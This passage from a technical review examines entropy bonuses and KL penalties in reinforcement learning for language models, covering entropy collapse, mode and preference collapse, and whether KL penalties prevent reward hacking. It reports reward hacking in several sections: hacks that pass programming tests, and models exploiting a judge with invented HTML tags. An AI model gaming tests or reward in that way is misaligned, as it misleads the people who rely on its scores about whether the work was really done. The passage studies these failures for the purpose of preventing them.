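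The other main argument for entropy bonuses is robustness. Zhang and colleagues cite Eysenbach and Levine, who proved that maximum-entropy learning solves certain robust versions of control problems. The toy problem suggests why robustness can be useful. If imprecise motors made the agent miss the narrow target more than about 9.5 per cent of the time, going to the good state would earn less than −1 on average, and the bad state would be the better choice. Preferring states where mistakes do little harm is sensible for some machines. A developer who wants this preference should treat it as part of the task, not just as a way of exploring.

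### How large the bias can be in a language model

The bias in Shen's bound is

λH ln( |A| / |A*|^(1/H) )

Here H is the maximum length of a response, not entropy. |A| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and |A*| is the number of optimal responses to the prompt.

The derivation compares the regularised optimum with a policy that is uniform over the optimal responses. The uniform policy earns the maximum reward and has an entropy of ln |A*|. The regularised optimum may earn less reward, but its reward plus λ times its entropy is at least as high as the uniform policy's, so the reward it loses is at most λ times its extra entropy. No policy can have more entropy than H ln |A|, the entropy of choosing every token uniformly at random, so the loss is at most λ(H ln |A| − ln |A*|), which is the same expression.

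For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response length of 1,000 tokens and a single optimal response, the expression equals 11,513λ. With a coefficient of 0.001, that is 11.5, more than ten times the reward of 1 that a correct answer usually earns. If ten tokens were equally good at every position, it would still be 9.2. For a small control task with four actions, 50 steps and one optimal sequence, the same coefficient gives only 0.07.

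These numbers are upper bounds, and a bound of 11.5 is uninformative when the loss cannot exceed 1, so it is more useful to calculate the exact optimum. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0. The softmax formula applies to whole responses, so with λ = 0.001 each right response is e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as each wrong one. But there are about e¹¹⁵¹³ possible responses. Right answers would get most of the probability only if more than one response in e¹⁰⁰⁰ were right, which is roughly what would happen if 37 per cent of the vocabulary were acceptable at every position. No mathematics problem has that large a share of right responses, so the optimal policy for this objective writes nearly random text and earns almost no reward.

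Language models trained with such coefficients often remain coherent, partly because they start from a pretrained model and stop training long before the optimum. The bound also applies to a full bonus, whereas the usual bonus, including the one in Shen's experiments, is local. Suppose one token leads to a right answer with probability q and every other token leads to failure. Under a local bonus, that token is exp(q/λ) times as likely as each of the others. With 100,000 tokens, it gets more than half the probability only if q exceeds about 11.5λ, which is 1.2 per cent for λ = 0.001 and 5.8 per cent for λ = 0.005. When the model succeeds less often than that, the bonus makes the text more random, which makes success even rarer. This calculation leaves out a great deal, but it suggests that a bonus may do little harm until its coefficient passes some threshold, and a great deal above it.

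Shen tested the role of sparse rewards in an artificial task with 100,000 actions. An ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were.

### Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

Developers add entropy bonuses when training language models to prevent entropy collapse, in which a policy becomes nearly deterministic early in training and stops finding new solutions. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) traces the collapse to which tokens training reinforces. A policy that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Reinforcing the likely token until the split is 0.95 to 0.05 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while reinforcing the unlikely one until the split is 0.8 to 0.2 raises it to 0.50. Pretrained models tend to be right where they are confident, so training mostly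 reinforces tokens that are already likely.

Entropy collapse also slows learning directly. Shen proves that, for a softmax policy, the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, so the gradient is zero when the entropy is zero. In one of Shen's runs, GRPO's test scores levelled off at about step 175, when the policy had lost most of its entropy.

A bonus that is too strong causes the opposite failure, an entropy explosion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with a coefficient of 0.005, and its entropy exploded by step 40. The distribution over the first token became nearly uniform across the vocabulary, and the output was mostly meaningless. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy did not explode, but average accuracy on five benchmarks was 44.5 per cent,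 barely above the 44.2 per cent the same algorithm reached without a bonus.

A plausible explanation for the sudden explosion is that the bonus pushes rare tokens harder as their probability rises, and there are enough of them to take over. In a softmax policy, the bonus pushes up the score of a token with probability p in proportion to p(−ln p − H), where H is again the entropy. The push is tiny at a probability of 10⁻⁸, but about 70 times larger at 10⁻⁶. Almost all tokens are this rare. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary had a probability above one in a million at each position.

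The safe range for the coefficient also depends on the training data. In *Magistral*, the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus on two datasets. With the same coefficient, entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on mathematics alone, but exploded when it trained on mathematics and code. The researchers dropped the bonus because it was unstable. They do not explain why the results differed, though a difference in how often the model succeeded on each dataset would fit the threshold calculation above.

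The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the maximum response length. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on the length of its answers. On MATH, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it at 4,096 tokens or more. The pattern was similar on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to zero, with a limit of 512.

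Their explanation is that errors accumulate. If the bonus raises the chance of an invalid token at each step to ε, and one such token ruins the answer, an answer of T tokens avoids this with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.001, that is 60 per cent for 512 tokens and under 2 per cent for 4,096. The predicted direction is right, but milder bonuses did far less damage than these figures suggest. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy on MATH fell only from 57.0 to 56.6 per cent. Either the bonus adds far fewer invalid tokens, or models can recover from some of them, or most answers are much shorter than the limit. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the same bonus even raised accuracy by 0.1 points on MATH and 0.2 on Countdown.

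A well-chosen entropy bonus is mostly harmless for language models but not very useful. Shen's results are slightly more favourable. An ordinary bonus raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 0.3 points for one model and 0.9 for another. The model with the smaller gain also matched GRPO's best score after 49 GPU-hours instead of 57.

### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

If the huge number of unsuitable tokens causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to leave them out of the entropy. Shen's method, AEnt, drops the least probable tokens, a fixed quarter or third of the vocabulary. It then rescales the remaining probabilities and rewards only the entropy among them. It also adjusts the coefficient, raising it when this clamped entropy falls below a set range and lowering it when the entropy rises above that range. AEnt reached similar accuracy with and without the adjustment.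 With a constant coefficient, however, entropy rose sharply partway through training, and the model produced longer answers with repeated reasoning instead of exploring usefully.

Huang and colleagues restrict the bonus much more. One version of their method counts only the two most probable tokens, and the other counts the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99 per cent of the probability. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 66.3 to 65.0 per cent when they counted ten tokens instead of two, and from 67.0 to 65.7 per cent when they raised the threshold to 99.9 per cent. This supports the view that the harm from entropy bonuses comes from rare tokens.

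Jiang and colleagues also restrict the bonus to certain positions in the text. Most tokens merely complete a phrase, while a few, such as "Then" or "Once", determine where the reasoning goes next, and these tend to have high entropy. Their method, SIREN, applies the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy and only among the most probable tokens there. It also replaces the bonus with a penalty on the squared distance between the current entropy and its level at the start of training, so a policy gains nothing by becoming more random than it was then.

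The table compares each method with training without a bonus and with an ordinary one. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Model and test | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt (Shen) | 1.5 billion parameters, six mathematics benchmarks | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 99 per cent set (Huang and colleagues) | 1.5 billion, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
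| 99 per cent set (Huang and colleagues) | 7 billion, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| SIREN (Jiang and colleagues) | 7 billion, five mathematics benchmarks | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |

The gains are consistent but small, at one to three points. Some may come from how the researchers chose which results to report. Shen, for example, tested the version of each model with the highest average test score, which inflates the results of every method, particularly those whose scores fluctuate. Huang and colleagues also found a large gain on a task where a learned reward model graded helpfulness, but they did not check for reward hacking, so that result shows only that the policy earned more reward.

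Comparisons between methods are even less certain. KL-Cov, an earlier method, applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Huang and colleagues found that it beat training without a bonus by 1.2 points on MATH, and Jiang and colleagues found that it did so by 0.3 points on average. Hu and colleagues found that it scored 1.9 points lower than plain GRPO. The teams used different models and benchmarks, but each also found its own method best overall.

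Hu and colleagues move the randomness from individual tokens to the prompt. They add a line with a random seed number to half of the training prompts. They reward low entropy when the prompt contains a seed and, with half the weight, high entropy when it doesn't. They want different seeds to lead to different lines of reasoning, each of which the model follows confidently. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 2.9 to 4.0 points higher than with GRPO for three models, but only 0.2 points higher for a fourth.

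### Asymmetric clipping

Developers can also control entropy without a bonus by changing the clipping rule in PPO and GRPO. These algorithms make several updates from each batch of samples, and clipping stops them from reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, usually 20 per cent. This upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens, because a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it, while a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28 per cent to maintain entropy and leaves the lower limit at 20 per cent.

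Rastogi and colleagues replaced the bonus with this rule and adjusted the upper limit by hand between 26 and 28 per cent. The rule kept entropy up on mathematics, where the bonus had let it fall, and allowed it to decline on mathematics and code, where the bonus had made it explode. Petrenko and colleagues automated the adjustment with a method that raises the upper limit when entropy is below its initial level and lowers the limit when entropy is above it. The method scored higher than DAPO with a fixed limit.

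Clipping itself also changes entropy, however. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses training on purely random rewards, which teach the model nothing. Without clipping, the expected change in entropy is zero, to a first approximation. For policies that concentrate their probability on a few tokens, as language models do, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Raising the upper limit may therefore work mainly by removing the decrease in entropy that clipping caused. If so, some of the entropy collapse that developers treat with entropy bonuses is a side effect of the algorithm, not a result of learning from the reward.

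Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which overstates the rise in a token's probability on average. Training then reaches the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, and both errors reduce entropy. After they corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy rose in a task where it had previously collapsed. They conclude that some reported cases of entropy collapse may have been artifacts of numerical precision.

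Preserving entropy in these ways was still useful. Models that Petrenko and colleagues first trained with DAPO or an explicit entropy control learned a second task better than those first trained with GRPO, which learned it poorly. But the best results on AppWorld, a benchmark in which models complete tasks by operating apps, came from a simpler algorithm called RLOO, with the more precise number format. RLOO makes only one update from each batch, so it needs no clipping, and the researchers ran it without an entropy term. It scored 79 per cent on the normal tasks and 71 per cent on the harder ones.

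## KL penalties and the policy they define as optimal

An entropy bonus pushes a language model towards uniform randomness over its vocabulary, and most of that randomness is nonsense. A KL penalty pushes it towards a reference policy that already writes coherent text, which suits language models better. But it still changes which policy is best. For a given prompt, let R(y) be the reward for a response y and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference policy gives it. Training maximises

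J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

### Deriving the optimum

Since R(y) equals β ln exp(R(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

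Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Any other policy has an objective value lower by β times its divergence from π*. If the reference is uniform, π* is the softmax policy that is optimal under an entropy bonus.

Suppose the reference policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last two are right and earn a reward of 1, while the first is wrong and earns 0. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The wrong answer loses most of its probability, and the two right answers keep their 3 to 1 ratio.

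### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the strongest case for the penalty. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to sum to 1. The formula for π* does the same, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(R(y)/β) as the likelihood. On this reading, fine-tuning uses the reward as evidence to update what the pretrained model learned about language.

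Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. Even if one story were the best, few people would want a model that could write only that story. A single best output might be enough for translation or summarisation, but a full distribution also lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

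They also note that maximising reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while some methods that match a target distribution, and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, do about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a good target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats it as a safety advantage of the penalty, because the trained model approximates the pretrained model updated on evidence, and a stronger penalty makes the update smaller.

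The weak point of the Bayesian interpretation is the likelihood, because Bayes' rule specifies how to combine a prior with evidence but not why exp(R(y)/β) should measure the strength of that evidence. Developers choose β largely by trial, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on such choices. They also say that it does not yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the optimal policy does give this relation if rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, in which case a divergence of d nats raises the average reward by √(2d) standard deviations.

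### The ratio of two answers

Because Z is the same for every response, it cancels when we compare two of them:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to explain why trained models lose diversity. If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays what it was in the reference, whatever the value of β. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, a common setting, the ratio of the better answer to the worse one is multiplied by e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, so the model will almost never write the worse answer, even if it is excellent.

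*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse, in the sense that every action keeps a non-zero probability. This guarantee is weak, because even a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies it.

When one answer has a higher reward but another is more likely under the reference policy, β determines which one the optimal policy makes more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the answer more likely under the reference had a reward of 0.75 and the less likely one had a reward of 1. Their reference log-probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95, so the higher-reward answer should become the more likely one when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the change occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

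GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings (a small β or equal verifiable rewards) tend to make the optimum itself concentrate on a single high-reward region. The argument is convincing for unequal rewards, but with equal rewards the optimum only keeps whatever imbalance the reference already had among the right answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β goes to zero with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. This is the policy closest to the reference among those that are always right.

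Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one right answer in many attempts, sometimes below that of the base model. Equal rewards cannot explain this, because on the training prompts the optimum always gives right answers at least as much total probability as the reference does. Either the developers left out the penalty, or training did not reach the optimum, or the damage appeared on new prompts.

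Dymetman attributes the loss of diversity to limits on what the network can represent. Suppose that five answers have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, that only the first three are right, and that the network can represent just two policies. One closely resembles the filtered reference but is right 93 per cent of the time. The other is right 98 per cent of the time but gives the third answer 88 per cent of the probability. The second policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 0.78 nats larger, so its 0.05 gain in accuracy outweighs the additional penalty whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.06. Lowering β therefore pushes this network towards a single answer, although it would bring a network that could represent any policy closer to the filtered reference.

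Many researchers instead blame the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argue that training minimises KL(π‖π*), which favours policies that cover one peak of the target well over those that cover all its peaks loosely. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this preference holds only if the policy is too simple to match the target. They also found that reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π) gives an optimum that still preserves the reference policy's probability ratio between equally rewarded answers. The dispute is therefore partly about how well a large network can match its target, which is hard to measure.

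### MARA

If the target is the problem, developers can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the reward of every response that scores above a threshold. In each batch, it takes the good response z that the reference considers most likely, and gives every other good response y the reward

R(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so all the good responses become equally likely. If one good response is 15 times as likely as another under the reference policy and β is 0.01, the less likely one needs an extra reward of only 0.01 × ln 15, or about 0.027.

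In a simple test, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model received a reward for writing either 1 or 2. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the required format. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was then trained on open-ended chat and scored with a reward model not used in training.

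| Training | Reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 0.186 |
| MARA, order swapped | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 0.193 |

The version with the swapped penalty scored clearly higher on reward and probably produced more distinct answers. The other version's gain in distinct answers is well within the margin of error, and neither version restored the starting model's semantic diversity. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules with the same number of reward evaluations, but the molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

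MARA has a drawback that these tests might not reveal. For responses above the threshold, the reference cancels out of the objective, leaving an entropy bonus. If some nonsensical responses score above the threshold, training will reward the model for spreading its probability over those too.

### Expected reward as the cause

The test with 1s and 2s is hard to reconcile with the view that collapse is simply a property of the optimal policy. The two answers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy should have kept the starting model's ratio between their probabilities. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the runs that ended with a single answer collapsed further than the optimal policy would.

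Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse a softmax policy that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no penalty. The logarithm of the ratio between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers take up the rest. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.5, so the rate is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the more likely answer pulls ahead although it is no better. Solving the equations numerically, the ratio grows from 1.5 to almost 5 by the time the policy is right 99 per cent of the time.

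This is a fact about the path of training, since every mixture of right answers maximises expected reward and the gradient happens to lead towards lopsided ones. The theorem also covers only the objective without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference ratio, but the pull is proportional to β, so at β = 0.001 it may be far too weak to matter before training stops. (Common estimators of the penalty also have biased gradients, which is a separate problem.) The two diagnoses are therefore compatible, because GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training would end and Sinha and colleagues describe why it can go wrong on the way.

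The proposed remedy is to divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group of samples. A rare correct answer then gets a larger reward than a common one, and the stable policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its original reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the modified version found all four. The modified version's distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method needs a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same. If every response in a group counts as different, all the frequencies are equal and the correction has no effect.

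### Preference collapse

When people disagree, the ratio formula can make the optimal policy more one-sided than either people's preferences or the reference. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that people prefer answer a to answer b are exp(R(a) − R(b)). If 70 per cent prefer a, the odds are 7/3. Suppose the reference gives a and b probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. With β = 1, the optimum has odds of 9 × 7/3 = 21, or about 95 to 5. If the reference had favoured b by 90 to 10, the optimum would still favour b, by about 79 to 21, although 70 per cent of people prefer a.

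Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced this argument in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that the bias remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and they call the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but vanish, preference collapse. Stopping training early cannot fully solve the problem, because the target is biased. Changing β cannot fully solve it either. In the first example, the odds exceed 9 for every positive β, so no setting gives odds of 70 to 30.

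Lowering β reduces the influence of the reference policy but exaggerates the majority preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the optimal policy raises preferences to the power 1/β, which is often 10 or 100. If the reference policy favors neither response and β = 0.1, a preference of 70 to 30 becomes about 4,800 to 1.

Removing the penalty makes the problem worse, since the option preferred by even a 51 per cent majority then gets all the probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, calls this "preference collapse" and credits the idea to Xiao and colleagues, who trace the bias in standard RLHF to the penalty itself. Both descriptions fit the formula, because the penalty softens the collapse that pure reward maximisation would cause but brings in the reference's biases as a side effect. *Diverse Preference Optimization*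 (2025) notes that developers commonly add the penalty to preserve diversity, but that Wang and colleagues in 2023 blamed it for the limited range of political views that RLHF models express.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus whose coefficient is exactly 1. The optimum is then proportional to exp(R(y)), which reproduces the 70 to 30 split. Applied to all possible strings, the bonus would also reward nonsense, so their practical version covers only responses that resemble natural language. They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model and the preferences implied by the reward model. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B, or by about 29 and 41 per cent. Since the new term targets this divergence directly, the result shows that the method works as predicted, but not that people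 found the models fairer or more useful.

Whether a model should match the split in labellers' preferences depends on the question. If 30 per cent of labellers prefer a wrong answer by mistake, a model that gives that answer 30 per cent of the time is less accurate. Matching makes more sense when labellers disagree about taste. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, but a model that reports the split would be more useful to the chain than one that recommends each dish in proportion to its support.

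*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the gap between the average benefit that RLHF delivers to people and the best that any policy could deliver within the same KL limit. It proves that this gap can be unboundedly large when the pairs of responses people compare are sampled in a correlated way. It also proves that a KL penalty and a KL cap are equivalent at the optimum, so replacing one with the other would not help.

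### Does staying close to the reference prevent reward hacking?

Developers also use KL penalties to limit reward hacking. A reward model learns from people's judgements of text that resembles the reference policy's output, so it should be fairly accurate on similar text. The argument is that a policy kept close to the reference will have to get its reward by producing text people would judge to be good, not by exploiting the reward model's errors. This case for the penalty assumes that the reference itself behaves acceptably, that the reward is accurate near it, that a small divergence rules out large changes in behaviour, and that the penalty achieves more than simpler precautions would.

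Even an acceptable reference policy can occasionally produce hacks, and the optimal policy can make them common. Suppose the reference solves a programming problem properly 2 per cent of the time and passes the tests with a hack 1 per cent of the time. Both kinds of response receive a reward of 1, so the optimal policy keeps their two-to-one ratio. With a small β, about a third of its responses will be hacks. The penalty protects much better against hacks that the reference hardly ever produces. If a hack receives 2 more reward than an honest answer and β is 0.1, the hack stays rarer than the honest answer as long as the reference makes it at least e²⁰, or about 500 million, times less likely.

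Distance from the reference also does not fully predict how accurate the reward is. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tracked a reward model's errors while periodically resetting the reference to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient rose sharply, then fell as the reward stabilised, and the errors fell with it. The reward model was more accurate by the end of the period after a reset than earlier in that period, even though the policy had moved farther from the reference.

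A modest divergence can also allow large changes in behavior. A policy that always does something the reference does with probability q has a divergence of at least −ln q. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats per response would therefore allow a policy to always do something the reference does in only about one of every 22,000 responses. A policy's written reasoning can also stay close to the reference's without faithfully describing how the policy reaches its answers.

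*Conditioning Predictive Models* cites evidence that explicit KL penalties often offer little benefit over the simpler precaution of stopping training early at a chosen KL divergence. At the same divergence, the penalties increased the reward model's score but not the true reward.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that in some cases even keeping the divergence tiny offers no protection. Like Majka and El-Mhamdi, they split the measure into a goal and an error, writing the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. The result again depends on whether X has a heavy tail.

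Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of an error greater than t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of 10⁻⁸. Now consider a policy that raises this to 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the reference. Errors above 10,000 average 20,000 in this distribution, so the average reward rises by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. The divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats

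If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise their average by only about 0.14.

A more extreme policy can achieve the same gain with even less divergence. Raising the probability of errors above a million to 0.00001 also adds about 20 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero, so for any β, some such policy gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. In the formula for π*, the total Z is infinite and there is no optimum. If utility itself has a light tail, however, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference can gain almost no utility.

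"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing. A user of the policy in the example would get ordinary responses 99.9 per cent of the time and responses with extremely high scores the rest of the time. The harm depends on what the high-scoring responses contain. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, and utility may increase too. A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 used in RLVR, prevents this form of the problem.

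They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens with reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score too highly. A policy that produced the best one 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and the tests measured the tail of the reward, from which they inferred that the error has a light tail too.

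They prove that if utility V and error X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. The result depends on independence, which they acknowledge real reward models seem to violate. In their counterexample without independence, utility is normally distributed, and errors occur only in responses whose utility is between −1 and 1. These errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a larger variance than utility. Very high scores then come almost entirely from errors in mediocre responses, so selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving utility.

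Earlier experiments suggest that reward-model errors often depend on the true reward in some way. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against small reward models eventually reduced the true reward. Kwa and colleagues note that this should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

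### Replacing the penalty

Experiments that drop or replace the KL penalty give a more practical test. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient. The rationale is that the true reward should change little between similar responses, so a sharp peak in the measured reward is probably an error. Training estimates the extra term by computing a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters. In one experiment, this increased the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

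The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred to reference responses. For GSM8K, it gives true accuracy, although a small language model judged the answers during training.

| Task and model size | Start | No penalty | KL penalty | KL with resets | Gradient regularisation |
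|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

The KL penalty helped when a judge scored the answers. Without it, the larger GSM8K model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, and models exploited the judge by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the same penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points. The penalty seems worthwhile mainly when the reward is easy to exploit.

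Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in every row of the table. On AlpacaFarm, however, GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so a policy that exploited its quirks would also score well. The theory assumes continuous actions, but language models produce discrete tokens. The researchers also warn that the method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong.

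Resetting the reference gave mixed results. On Reddit summaries, it raised the one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, but made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was already at 82.5 per cent. With the most accurate reward model on AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation. Repeated resets let the policy drift any distance from the original model, so these gains are further evidence that the reward's accuracy does not depend on the policy staying close to that model.

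### Restrained exploration and narrow references

A KL penalty discourages departures from the reference policy even where the reference is wrong. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model that wrote out additions step by step. They trained it on numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few critical tokens where the model tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. Under a standard penalty, the model's probability of getting these tokens right often rose and then fell back towards its starting value.

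Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty at each token by a measure of the reference model's certainty, raised to a chosen power. The reference model's certainty was about 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere. If its certainty elsewhere was close to 1, a power of 10 would reduce the penalty at critical tokens to about a quarter. With the modified penalty, the trained model learned eight-digit addition significantly better and kept its gains on the critical tokens. Some of the improvement may have come from a weaker penalty overall, since the multiplier never exceeds 1. The method cannot help where the reference model is wrong but confident.

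Misplaced confidence can destabilise training. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network that imitated an expert. For each situation, the network gave a bell curve of actions with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The penalty's gradient then contains the term

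β (a − μ)/σ²

where a is the action that the new policy takes. If a differs from μ by 0.5, this term is 50β for σ = 0.1 and 5,000β for σ = 0.01, so it can easily overwhelm the gradient from the reward.

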